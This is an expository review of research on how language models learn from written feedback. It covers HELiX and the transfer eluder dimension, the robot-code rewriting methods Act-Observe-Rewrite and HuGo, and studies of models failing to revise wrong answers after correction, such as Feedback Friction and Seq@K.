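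On the film task, this method succeeded in 73% of cases when it could try up to 20 recommendations, and in 86% with up to 60. The best ordinary prompting method reached 42% and 48% with the same feedback and limits, so tripling the limit added only six points. More comments may not help much if a model loses track of a requirement or misreads one, and how the agent keeps track of what it has learned seems to matter a lot.

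Robotics researchers have kept using the approach of rewriting control programs, but on their own tasks. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a language model revises a robot arm's Python code after looking at reward records, logs of how far the arm got, and images of key moments. Unlike a score such as OPRO's, the images can show where the arm was when it failed.

*HuGo* (2026) applies a similar method to humanoid robots. Revising the programs raised success rates by up to 40 percentage points over picking the best unrevised one. The system reached about 80% or more on four of its five tasks. The programs often moved the robot's hands straight to the width of a box without first leaving room around it, so the hands swept against its sides. With one of the low-level controllers, adding a short hint about geometry raised the success rate of the best of ten programs from 24.9% to 72.3%.

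## The view that words teach faster than rewards

A comment can contain more information than a score, so an agent that understands comments should need fewer attempts to learn a task. Xu and colleagues formalised this intuition and proved that an agent can learn from comments alone if certain assumptions hold. They also proved that on some tasks it needs exponentially fewer attempts than an agent that sees only rewards. They designed an algorithm, HELiX, and tested it with a language model on Battleship and Minesweeper.

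The main difficulty is that there is no obvious way to measure the information in a sentence. A teacher can make the same point in many ways, and a long comment may contain nothing useful. In the theory, a comment's information depends on which explanations of the task it rules out.

### Hypotheses, losses and regret

Suppose an agent bets repeatedly on a coin that lands on one side 80% of the time. The agent doesn't know which side. After each bet, the teacher says how the coin landed.

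A *hypothesis* describes the task fully enough to determine the reward for every action and the comments the teacher would make. There are two here, "the coin favours heads", which we assume is true, and "the coin favours tails". The *reward mapping* gives the reward for each action under a given hypothesis. If the reward is the chance of winning the bet, a bet on heads has a reward of 0.8 under the first hypothesis and a bet on tails has a reward of 0.2.

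The *hypothesis verifier* checks a hypothesis against a comment and returns a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means the two are consistent. In a simple version, the comment "It landed on tails" gives the tails hypothesis a loss of 0 and the heads hypothesis a loss of 1. If the coin lands on heads in seven of ten tosses, the heads hypothesis, which is true, has an average loss of 0.3, and the tails hypothesis has an average loss of 0.7, so the agent should bet on heads even though three comments supported tails.

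The theory measures learning by regret, as in LLF-Bench's bandit problems:

Regret(T) = sum over T rounds of (best possible reward − expected reward of the agent's action)

An agent that bets on tails ten times has a regret of 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6. A "no-regret" algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

Hypotheses about language tasks are richer, and in one of the paper's examples each is a set of criteria for marking a story summary. An agent writes a summary, and the teacher replies that it misses something about the main character's motivation. Criteria that include the character's motivation fit this comment and get a loss of 0, while criteria that cover only length get a higher loss. If the teacher gave only a score of 0.7, it could fit both sets of criteria.

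The same framework covers other kinds of teaching. If the teacher only says which of two answers is better, the verifier checks whether a hypothesis ranks them the same way. If the teacher demonstrates the right action, the verifier checks whether that action would be best under the hypothesis.

### What the agent must be able to do

One of the three assumptions Xu and colleagues make is that the agent has access to the reward mapping, so it can work out how good any action would be if a given hypothesis were true. A language model can plausibly do this in simple cases. For example, if told that a user likes family comedies from the 1990s, it can assess whether a film fits that description.

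Another assumption is that the agent has a verifier, so it can judge whether a hypothesis fits a comment without having to predict what the teacher will say. This is sensible because recognising that a comment fits is usually much easier than writing the comment.

The third is that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that no other hypothesis fits the comments better on average than the true one. Unbiased feedback can still contain random mistakes. If the verifier in the coin game misjudges one comment in ten, the expected loss of the true hypothesis rises from 0.2 to 0.26 and that of the false one falls from 0.8 to 0.74. The agent can still tell them apart, though it may need a few more tosses.

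The assumption fails if mistakes are systematic, as when a teacher always names the wrong side or an agent always takes the teacher to mean the opposite. More comments would then only make the agent surer of the wrong answer.

The true hypothesis also has to be among those the agent considers. An agent that considers only hypotheses about which decade of films people prefer will never learn that this user cares about the director.

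### The transfer eluder dimension

The theory measures a task's difficulty by how long an agent can remain ignorant of the rewards while reading comments, if its attempts are chosen to teach it as little as possible. The *transfer eluder dimension* is the length of the longest possible run of attempts in which, for each attempt, two hypotheses that are still plausible after all the earlier comments predict different rewards. If this dimension is small, a few comments are enough to determine the reward of every action.

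The transfer eluder dimension takes its name from the eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013 for agents that see rewards. "Transfer" refers to inferring rewards from comments.

Formally, take earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ, a new action a, and a tolerance ε. The new action is *ε-transfer independent* of the earlier ones if there are two hypotheses η and η′ for which

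Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, o, η)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε², but |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| > ε.

On the left, the comments o are those the teacher would make if η′ were true, ℓ is the verifier's loss, and ℓ_min is the lowest expected loss that any hypothesis could get on those comments. The left condition therefore holds when η fits the comments almost as well as possible, and the right condition holds when the two hypotheses still predict clearly different rewards for a. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some tolerance no smaller than ε, each action is independent of all those before it.

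In the coin game, the first bet counts because its reward differs by 0.6 between the two hypotheses. After that bet, the false hypothesis has an expected loss 0.6 above the true one's. A second bet would count only if that excess were at most ε² for some ε below 0.6, but ε² is then less than 0.36. The dimension is therefore 1 for any tolerance below 0.6. A real agent would need several tosses because individual comments depend on luck. The definition ignores luck by using expected comments, and the regret bound accounts for it separately.

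At the other extreme, if the teacher's comments are random text, every hypothesis fits them equally well no matter how many the agent reads, and the dimension is infinite.

### Finding a hidden solution

In the paper's central example, a solution has L steps, each chosen from S possibilities. Only one sequence is correct and earns a reward of 1, and every other sequence earns 0. A four-digit combination lock is such a task, with S = 10 and L = 4.

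The table gives the paper's bounds on the dimension for four kinds of feedback and their values for three problem sizes.

| What the teacher reveals | Bound | S = 10, L = 4 | S = 10, L = 8 | S = 100, L = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right or wrong | S^L | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Place of the first mistake | about S × L | 40 | 80 | 400 |
| First mistake and its correction | L | 4 | 8 | 4 |
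| The full answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With only "right" or "wrong", the agent has to try the combinations one by one. If the teacher says which digit is the first wrong one, the agent can find the first digit, then the second, and so on. It makes at most nine wrong guesses per digit, so it opens the lock by the 37th attempt. (The paper gives the bound as S × L + 1, or 41.) If the teacher also supplies the right digit, each comment settles at least one position, so four comments are always enough, however many possible digits there are.

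Doubling the length of the combination squares the first figure but only doubles the second and third. This is the exponential advantage in the paper's abstract. (The appendix prints the losses for the last two rows the wrong way round, so that a hypothesis is penalised for agreeing with the teacher. This looks like a typing error and doesn't affect the result.)

A comment can also give the agent enough information to work out the answer without stating it. In another example, the agent has to find a string of 20 zeros and ones. If it hears only "right" or "wrong" after each guess, it may have to try more than a million strings. When the teacher says which positions are right, the agent can flip the other digits and have the answer on its second attempt.

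### How much of the advantage comes from words

These results are correct, but they compare comments with an unusually uninformative reward. Suppose the lock gave a quarter of the reward for each correct digit before the first mistake. A reward of 0.25 would show that the first digit was right and the second wrong, just as the comment about the first mistake does. The exponential gap between those two rows of the table would disappear. A correction would still be about ten times as efficient, since the reward wouldn't reveal the right digit.

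So the advantage comes from extra information, which a teacher can sometimes put into a number but can usually express more easily in words. All-or-nothing rewards are also common in practice, because developers train models on maths and coding problems by checking whether the final answer is correct or the tests pass.

The example also assumes an agent with no idea which combinations are likely, which is rarely true of a language model. If a model already solves a maths problem on 30% of its attempts, it needs between three and four attempts on average to find a correct answer, even when it is told only whether each answer is right. Comments cannot improve on that exponentially. The advantage that the theory predicts for language feedback should be largest on problems that the model almost never solves by itself.

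*Critique-GRPO* (2025) describes a training method that combines critiques with numerical rewards. An appendix uses the transfer eluder dimension to derive an exponential reduction in the number of samples needed. Both qualifications presumably apply to this result too.

Training experiments provide more direct support. In *Text2Grad*, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with textual critiques and got consistently better results than with scalar rewards on summarisation, code generation and question answering. This is good evidence that critiques contain useful information that scores leave out, but better final results don't show that the models learned faster. Nie and colleagues' experiments with hidden functions provide similar evidence.

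### When comments are no harder to learn from than rewards

Xu and colleagues show that an agent learning only from comments is at no disadvantage when the feedback is *discriminative*. Feedback is discriminative if, whenever two hypotheses predict different rewards for an action, the comments on that action also separate them. In symbols, there has to be a constant C such that

|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)|² ≤ C × (expected loss of η′ − lowest possible expected loss),

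where the comments are those the teacher would make if η were true. For such feedback, the transfer eluder dimension, with losses multiplied by C, is no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension for learning from rewards.

The proof starts from the longest run in which every attempt can still surprise an agent that reads comments. Before each attempt, the earlier comments have failed to separate two hypotheses that disagree about the next reward. Comments separate hypotheses at least as well as rewards do, so the earlier rewards would have failed to separate these two as well. The same run would therefore surprise an agent that sees rewards instead, so that agent's longest run is at least as long.

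If a teacher writes "seven out of ten, but the ending drags", the agent can treat the score as a reward of 0.7, ignore the rest and use any standard method for learning from rewards. The comment about the ending can only help, provided that the agent reads it correctly.

A lot of useful feedback isn't discriminative. An agent told "Go south next" can learn what to do without learning how good its last move was, and a comparison between two essays doesn't show whether either is good. The theorem offers no guarantee in these cases. In the lock example, the full answer determines every reward, but only because one combination is correct and all others earn 0.

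### How HELiX chooses an action

The name stands for "Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration". In its theoretical form, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Take a random action and read the comment.
2. Drop every hypothesis whose average loss so far is more than a set margin above the lowest.
3. If a single action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, take it.
4. Otherwise, find the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and take the action that is best under it.
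5. Read the new comment and go back to step 2.

Step 3 keeps the agent from investigating differences that don't matter. If every remaining theory about a user's taste leads to the same film recommendation, the agent doesn't need to know which theory is right. Step 4 follows a standard principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent gets a high reward if the promising hypothesis is true, and if it is false, a useful comment will provide evidence against that hypothesis.

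In ordinary prompting, a model reads the conversation so far and replies, much like an agent that picks one hypothesis that fits the comments and acts on it. Such an agent may settle for an acceptable action and never test a better one. Xu and colleagues conjecture that this approach has no regret guarantee in general.

For HELiX they do prove a guarantee. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the bound on regret is

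T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d,

where T is the number of rounds, N is the number of meaningfully different hypotheses and d is the transfer eluder dimension. Two hypotheses that the verifier can't tell apart, such as paraphrases, count as one.

The number of hypotheses has little effect on the bound. Squaring that number, say from a trillion to a trillion trillion, raises the bound by only 19%. This is important because there are so many ways to describe a task. The dimension matters more, but less than one might expect from the lock table. Going from a dimension of 10,000 to one of 40 reduces the bound by a factor of about 16.

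With the other factors fixed, halving the average regret per round takes 16 times as many rounds. Standard methods that learn from rewards need only four times as many, because their regret grows with √T. Xu and colleagues attribute the slower learning to how little they assume about the verifier, and they recover √T growth in regret when the verifier extracts the reward from the comment and uses squared errors.

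The bound is also very loose for short tasks. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so regret over 20 rounds can't exceed 20, but the full formula gives more than 70 even with two hypotheses and a dimension of 1. In that case, the bound falls below the number of rounds only after more than 8,000 rounds. Worst-case bounds are often loose, and HELiX may do far better in practice, but the theorem can't explain a good result in the experiments, where games last 20 moves.

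### Running HELiX with a language model

No computer can list every possible description of a task, so the practical version uses a handful. At each turn, the model is prompted for several hypotheses that fit the comments so far, and the best action under each. No separate verifier checks the hypotheses, so the method relies on the model not to propose any that the comments have ruled out. A second prompt then has the model score every action under every hypothesis from 0 to 1.

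In Battleship, the agent fires at the cells of a grid to find hidden ships. The scores might look like this (the hypotheses and numbers are made up):

| Hypothesis | Fire at A3 | Fire at C5 | Fire at A5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ship lies along row A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| The ship lies down column 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The ship covers A5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A5 has the top score in every row, so HELiX fires there. Without the last hypothesis and its action, no cell would have the top score in every row, so HELiX would look for the highest score in the whole table and find a tie between A3 and C5.

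Such ties are probably common, because the model proposes each action to suit a particular hypothesis and so naturally gives that pair a score near 1. HELiX breaks ties in favour of the proposal the model wrote first, on the grounds that models tend to write their best idea first. In these cases, its "optimistic exploration" may not differ much from ordinary prompting.

One variant handles ties better. It also scores some random actions from the model, and subtracts their average score under each hypothesis from the scores of the other actions. "Fire anywhere on the map" gives every action a high score, so the subtraction leaves almost nothing. "Fire along the edge" gives random shots low scores, so an edge shot keeps most of its score. The variant therefore favours hypotheses that single out particular actions.

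The scoring prompt also departs from the theory. It has the model judge whether an action is "aligned with the hypothesis", which is not quite the same as estimating how much reward the action would earn if the hypothesis were true. In one published transcript, the hypothesis is that a two-cell ship might lie near A5, and the model scores A5 at 1.0, E5 at 0.3 and E2 at 0.1. These are reasonable scores for agreement with the hypothesis, but they don't indicate how likely a hit is.

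### Battleship and Minesweeper

Xu and colleagues tested HELiX using Claude-Sonnet-3.5 v2, an Anthropic model from 2024, with three hypotheses per turn and at most 20 turns per game. In Battleship, the agent learned whether each shot had hit and how large the ship was, and saw the updated board. In Minesweeper, it uncovered cells and saw how many mines were next to each. The hidden reward in Minesweeper was 0.2 for a safe cell, 1 for finishing the game and −0.2 for an invalid move.

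The main baseline used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it acts, and produced one hypothesis and one action per turn. HELiX collected more reward than this baseline in both games, and the paper reports an especially large margin for agents that explore strategically in Minesweeper. HELiX also beat a version of itself without the consensus step. The variant with random actions did significantly better than the others. The paper shows these results as curves and doesn't list the final scores.

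HELiX used about four times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as the baseline, 2.8 million against 0.7 million in Battleship and 2.1 million against 0.55 million in Minesweeper. Scoring three actions under three hypotheses might be expected to use nine times as many, and the increase was smaller partly because better play ends games sooner. But the baseline might also have improved if it had used that many tokens, for example by producing several answers and choosing the most common one. Newer models may gain less from HELiX, since they already consider several possibilities before they act.

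The experiments are also weak evidence that words teach faster than rewards, because none of the agents learned from rewards alone. They test whether an agent can make better use of the same feedback by comparing hypotheses, and it seems that it can. Li, Jiang and Li's film recommendation results, where an algorithm tracked the user's requirements outside the conversation, suggest the same.

The feedback in these games is also unusually easy to interpret because it consists of facts about the board, such as "Hit at D2". It doesn't include the kind of comment a person would make about an essay or a program, such as that the agent's strategy is poor or that it has misunderstood the task.

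### Where the theory may not apply

A small transfer eluder dimension guarantees that HELiX will learn efficiently in the long run, but a task with a large one can still be easy. Suppose a teacher always names the best action but says nothing about the others. The agent can follow this advice and act perfectly from its second attempt. But it never learns what the other actions are worth, so no amount of feedback can rule out hypotheses that differ on those values, and the dimension is infinite.

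Xu and colleagues give this example themselves. HELiX handles it because all the remaining hypotheses agree on the best action, so step 3 applies at once. Xu and colleagues suggest that a better measure would track how much the feedback reveals about the best action, but they leave this as an open problem. The objection doesn't apply to the lock example, because searching 10,000 equally likely combinations does take thousands of attempts. However, the dimension can't rank two real tasks by difficulty. Nobody can estimate it directly when the agent is a language model, so a developer can't use it to choose between two styles of feedback.

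The basic theory also covers only one fixed task, in which the hidden hypothesis never changes and the agent keeps every comment it has received. An extension lets the situation vary from round to round, as long as the agent knows which situation it is in and a single hypothesis covers them all. Neither version covers whether a model will remember a correction later.

The most doubtful assumption is that the agent interprets comments correctly. The theoretical algorithm permanently discards any hypothesis that fails the test in step 2, so a run of misread comments can eliminate the true one. The language model version can recover because it proposes new hypotheses each turn, but with only three guesses it may never consider the right one.

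Xu and colleagues checked this by hand on ten games of Battleship and found the true hypothesis among the model's proposals at 96% of the steps. This is encouraging, but three guesses would hardly ever include a correct description of the whole board early in a game, so they presumably counted much less specific hypotheses. They also didn't measure how often the model proposed hypotheses that it should have ruled out. In one transcript, the model stated that it had hit a single ship at A3, A4 and A5, and then suggested that the ship might run vertically, which is impossible for a ship that covers three cells in one row.

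The speedup comes from ruling out wrong answers. If the teacher says that the second digit of the combination is wrong, a perfect verifier eliminates every combination with that digit in second place. A language model given the same comment may generate a reply that agrees with it and then repeat the digit.

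## The view that models resist correction

A model can fail to use a comment even when the comment is right and the model has repeated it back correctly. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by giving models up to ten attempts at each problem, with comments from a teacher that knew the answer. Accuracy levelled off below the level they thought the feedback should allow. They attribute most of the remaining errors to feedback resistance, a model's failure to change a wrong answer after clear and accurate feedback.

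Their multiple-choice results support this conclusion well. But on hard maths and arithmetic, many of the errors could just as easily come from a lack of ability, since a model can accept a correction and still be unable to finish the problem.

### Ten attempts with a teacher that knows the answer

The experiment covered nine tasks: competition maths (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA, a very difficult science test), and two kinds of five-digit multiplication. The models were Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

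After each wrong answer, the model received feedback and tried again, with all its earlier answers and the comments on them in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues compared three grades of feedback:

- **Binary:** the model learns only that its answer was incorrect.
- **Self-generated:** the same model, now shown the correct answer, explains what went wrong.
- **Strong-model:** GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, writes the explanation instead.

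For AIME, MATH-500, GPQA and the multiplication tasks, the teacher also had a worked solution. For the others it had only the final answer.

The teacher had instructions not to reveal the answer, and a filter replaced any correct final answer in its comments with "[masked]". This is a sensible precaution, but it makes trivia an odd test of resistance. If a model doesn't know who wrote a book, the teacher can reject wrong names without supplying the right one, and the model may run out of guesses without having ignored any feedback.

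A geometry problem shows this resistance more clearly. Llama 4 Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. The correct answer is 1/2, but the model answered 1/4 because it took the region around the centre to be a smaller rectangle with sides half as long. The feedback explained that the region's edges are generally slanted and that 1/4 was wrong. When the researchers asked the model whether it had updated its understanding, it said yes and summarised the explanation accurately, but then answered 1/4 again.

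Models claimed to understand the feedback in more than 95% of their replies to such questions. A model's acknowledgement is therefore little evidence that it will act on the feedback.

### The shortfall and the gains

Jiang and colleagues compare each model with a *target accuracy*, the accuracy of an ideal model that used all the feedback it received. They refer to their analysis of the remaining errors for the calculation, but don't print a formula. The most natural reading is

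target accuracy = final accuracy + share of problems left unsolved because of resistance.

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems, and 15 of the 20 failures are attributed to resistance and the other five to poor feedback. The target is then 95%, the score if the model had also solved those 15, and the shortfall is 15 points. On this reading, the shortfall and the amount of resistance are the same measurement, so one can't be used to confirm the other.

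Even the best models ended 15–25% below the target on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so if these are percentage points, the AIME shortfall is about five to seven problems.

The improvement before the plateau also needs to be compared with the gain from retrying alone. The researchers count a problem as solved once the model gets it right, so accuracy can't fall from one attempt to the next. A model with an independent 30% chance of success on each attempt would solve 97% of problems within ten attempts without using any feedback. Binary feedback is the control, since a model told only that it was wrong can do little more than try again.

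Explanations helped much more than this control did. After ten attempts on AIME, Llama 4 Maverick had solved about 47% of the problems with binary feedback and 73.3% with strong-model feedback. On GPQA, it had solved about 86% and 96.5%. Compared with binary feedback, strong-model feedback raised Scout's score by 33.3 points on AIME and 13.1 on GPQA, and Llama 3.3's by 26.7 and 6.6. On AIME, the explanations led each model to solve eight to ten more problems. The models therefore made considerable use of good comments in the same experiment that found resistance.

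### Resistance or lack of ability

The researchers had another OpenAI model, o4-mini, read Claude's attempts at the unsolved problems and the comments on them, and assign a cause to each failure. The table shows the results. The remaining failures had other causes, such as an ambiguous question or an answer in the wrong format.

| Task | Claude 3.7: resistance | Claude 3.7: poor feedback | With extended thinking: resistance | With extended thinking: poor feedback |
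| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 28.0% | 62.8% | 30.8% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 25.0% | 71.7% | 28.3% |
| GPQA | 100% | 0% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The 100% figures for AIME are based on a handful of problems per model. The GPQA figures for extended thinking match six errors out of seven and one out of seven, so they are probably based on just as few.

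Two people checked the labels on a sample of 50 errors from each task and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time, although AIME is unlikely to have supplied 50 unsolved problems. This agreement shows that people and the labelling model apply the categories in the same way, but not that the categories separate a model that ignores a comment from one that can't carry it out. The labelling prompt included a category for problems beyond the model's knowledge, but the published table has no such column. AIME is a hard competition, so some of the failures probably came from the difficulty of the maths.

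Multiple-choice questions provide much better evidence. GPQA has four options per question, so a model that picked a new option each time it was told "incorrect" would find the right one by its fourth attempt, without knowing any science. Yet after ten attempts with binary feedback, Maverick had about 28 of the 198 questions wrong. Even with full explanations, it had about seven wrong. MMLU Pro has ten options, so ten attempts are also enough to try them all. Jiang and colleagues report that models often stayed with one or two options through several rounds of correction. Neither missing knowledge nor badly written explanations can account for this, because the models could have found the answer by elimination.

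The multiplication results are harder to interpret. In one task, the numbers are in base 16, where the digits run from 0 to 9 and then A to F, so that 69837 × 17635 = 9A3BDDD63. The filter hid only the final sum, so the teacher could reveal all the intermediate products. No model got more than 20% of these problems right after ten attempts, and Jiang and colleagues take this as a severe failure to use feedback.

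But both Claude models became almost perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication in the same experiment. Lack of practice in base 16 seems a better explanation for the difference than resistance. A model can accept every correction and still slip in a long sum. The teacher also made mistakes in base 16, which the researchers acknowledge and allow for by setting a lower target. (The paper's sample solution for ordinary multiplication uses different numbers from the question above it, and its total is off by 141,000. This is probably a slip in the illustration, given how well Claude did.)

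### Making the model give a different answer

If models repeat themselves, software could force them to try something new. Jiang and colleagues first tried raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, by 0.15 after each attempt. The Llama 4 models' answers became more varied but hardly more accurate.

They then added rejection sampling. The model produced 25 answers per round, and the software discarded any that had already failed and picked one of the rest at random. If none remained, it picked one of the 25. Accuracy improved on both multiple-choice and open questions, but it stayed below the target. On a question with four options, the method can fail only if all 25 answers repeat rejected options in round after round.

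Rejection sampling discards answers the model has already been told are wrong, without using the explanation, so its success suggests that part of the problem is models repeating their answers. However, a different answer is often just as wrong. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning (2026)* describes a chemistry model that abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers when told they were wrong, but fixed only about 6% of its incorrect ones.

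### GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5

Klissarov and colleagues ran a similar test on stronger models, before training any of them to use feedback better. They gave GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models several turns of comments on their answers to problems from HardMath2 (graduate-level applied maths), ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), Codeforces (competitive programming) and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (mixed reasoning problems). Larger Gemini models generally did better than smaller ones, and GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On HardMath2, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro started at almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gained more from the later turns, so first-attempt accuracy doesn't fully determine how much a model improves.

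The teachers rarely gave the answer away. The researchers searched the comments for the solution and had a language model judge whether they revealed it, and found possible leaks in 0.3% of cases.

All the models still left many problems unsolved, which the researchers describe as a limited ability to use feedback. But the evaluation doesn't include attempts without comments or an estimate of what a perfectly responsive model could have achieved. With problems this hard, a low final score could come from resistance to correction or from their difficulty.

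They also publish conversations in which Gemini 2.5 Flash repeats its answer exactly, and suggest that the model lacks "in-context plasticity", the ability to change its output in response to new information. In the main example, the model has to describe how the solution of an equation behaves when a quantity z is very large, and answers −1/z. The teacher objects to the assumption that the solution becomes small, and the model repeats its answer. The teacher then points out that putting −1/z into the equation gives

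z⁻² − 2z⁻³ − z⁻⁴,

and advises the model to cancel the −2z⁻³. The model repeats its answer again, this time without any reasoning.

On the maths shown, the model had good grounds for keeping its answer. The equation requires this expression to equal z⁻², and the answer only needs to give the leading-order behaviour, the part that dominates when z is large. At z = 100, the first term is 0.0001, which equals z⁻², and the other two add up to about −0.000002, so −1/z satisfies the equation to leading order. The answer the researchers count as correct, 1 + 1/√z, satisfies it too. The paper abridges the question, and the full version may contain a condition that rules out −1/z, but the quoted comments don't mention one.

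In another of the three published comparisons, the answer the model repeats also seems to be right. The task is to approximate a function when a parameter ε is small, and the difference between the model's formula and the accepted one shrinks to zero as ε does. The teacher still tells the model that its formula isn't valid. The remaining comparison is the only one in which the model clearly acknowledges the comments and then settles on a wrong answer.

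The three conversations show that researchers need to check the answer key before they count a repeated answer as resistance. They don't show how common such marking problems are, and marking problems can't explain low scores on tasks with a single clear solution.

### Earlier signs of trouble in conversations

*MINT* (2023) tested models over several turns, with tools and with comments from GPT-4 acting as the user. The comments improved success rates by 2 to 17 percentage points. However, models that did better in a single turn didn't necessarily do better over several. Training on example answers and on human preferences, the usual ways of turning a raw language model into an assistant, made multi-turn performance worse in most of the models tested, possibly because it mostly rewarded a good first reply and gave the models little practice in revising one.

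Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a related weakness even when the user didn't criticise the models. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with a simulated user who either gave the whole task at once or revealed it over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average in the longer conversations. The models lost some of their best-case ability, but mostly they became less reliable. When they made a mistake early in a conversation, they tended not to recover.

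The user here adds missing details rather than pointing out mistakes, so this isn't a test of correction. It is still relevant because a second attempt at a problem also takes place in a conversation that contains a bad first attempt. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them, not to a lack of ability. As evidence, they report that a method for bridging the mismatch considerably reduces the loss. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, reduced it by training instead, and report that even frontier models still had the weakness in the first half of 2026.

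### Why a model might repeat a wrong answer

Jiang and colleagues looked for causes of resistance and mostly found factors that don't predict it. Familiarity with the subject doesn't seem to matter. On PopQA, they used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a model had read about something, and found no consistent relationship with improvement. Longer calculations didn't reduce improvement either, since Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit.

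The three Llama models also had different weak spots. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of them failed to solve, only two were unsolved by all three. Most of the questions were therefore solvable with this kind of feedback.

The findings on confidence changed between versions of the paper. An early version measured confidence by the average probability the model gave to each token of its answer, and found that this didn't predict resistance. In the published version, Jiang and colleagues use semantic entropy and conclude that confident answers do resist correction. To calculate semantic entropy, researchers sample several answers to a question and group those with the same meaning. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is

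H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

H is 0 if all the answers agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. A low value means the model keeps giving the same answer.

The second measure seems better suited to the question, because most of the tokens in a long answer are predictable whether or not the conclusion is certain. But part of the relationship would appear even if models ignored feedback. A model whose answers vary will sometimes reach the right one just by trying again, while a model that always gives the same wrong answer won't. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to show that feedback adds less to plain retrying when entropy is low.

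Another explanation is that the wrong answer is still in the prompt. Language models tend to copy text they have just read, and a record of a failed attempt contains exactly the text that the model should avoid. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six small models that called software tools or repaired programs. For a failed action a in a context C, he defines the corrective gain as

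G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, error message),

where π is the probability that the model produces the action. G is positive if seeing the failure makes the model less likely to repeat it. It was negative for all six models. When Gumaan compared four possible actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

He then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. Most of the effect remained, and he attributes 83% of it to the presence of the failed action's text. Telling the model not to repeat the action didn't help, perhaps because the instruction has to refer to the same text. Replacing the failed action with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the attempt made exact repetition more common, since the prompt was then the same one that had produced the mistake.

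The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and the copying effect weakened as models grew, so it would be a mistake to apply the numbers to GPT-5. Still, Jiang and colleagues' prompts also contained every earlier wrong answer, so copying may have contributed to their results. If so, binary feedback isn't a perfectly neutral control, because the list of failures could make retrying less effective than starting afresh.

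In larger models, it may matter who appears to have written the wrong answer. *Position Matters More Than Channel (2026)* tested this on borderline questions that a model had first got wrong. When the earlier reasoning appeared as the model's own turn in the conversation, a note without reasons led to the correct answer in 23.3% of cases. When the same reasoning appeared as a quotation from another participant, the rate was 44.8%. Adding reasons to the note raised the rates to 71.4% and 80.0%, respectively. Copying alone can't explain the difference between the conditions, because the text was the same in both. The difference is consistent with models' blind spot for errors in their own output.

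### Whether newer models do better

The gap seems to have narrowed in the leading models but hasn't closed. Nobody appears to have repeated Jiang and colleagues' experiment with models from the second half of 2026, so this judgement is based on different tests. AIME would not be much use for repeating the experiment, because the best models now solve nearly all its problems at the first attempt.

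*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence because it compares feedback with independent retries. Both of its measures count a problem as solved if any of K attempts succeeds. In Pass@K, the model starts afresh each time. In Seq@K, it sees its failed attempts and the feedback on them. The difference between the two scores is the benefit of feedback over simply trying again.

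Across seven benchmarks and 16 models, this benefit was sometimes very large. On a test of reasoning with specialist knowledge, no model solved more than about four of the 28 problems (14%) in five independent attempts. With feedback, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 14 (50%). The test is small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Yen and colleagues also cite *RefineBench*, a 2025 benchmark on which targeted feedback brought frontier models close to a perfect score.

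Part of the improvement may come from what the feedback contained. In some of Yen and colleagues' experiments, the critic could see the marking criteria, and models then tended to fix far more of the requirements they had failed. Adding a missing item to an answer is probably easier than giving up a mistaken line of reasoning, which Jiang and colleagues' maths problems required.

The models also differed greatly. On HumanEval Pro, a programming benchmark, the best and worst of four models were only 10.8 points apart after five independent attempts. When they received details of the failed tests, the gap grew to 51.7 points. On AdvancedIF, a test of following complicated instructions, feedback narrowed the gap from 33.3 points to 6.7. The general claim that language models resist correction is therefore less useful than it was, because so much depends on the model and the task.

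Even when a model changes its answer, it may address only part of the criticism. Yen and colleagues examined 842 revisions and found that 44% addressed all the feedback. Some models resubmitted their attempt unchanged, and some revisions fixed every point raised but broke a requirement that the earlier version had met.

Models' responses to feedback can also look less impressive when compared with how well they do without it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect (2026)* planted errors in answers and simulated users who pointed them out in more or less detail. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 81.7% of the errors without feedback, 84.9% with a vaguer comment and 90.9% with a more specific one. The more specific comments therefore roughly halved the share of errors left unfixed.

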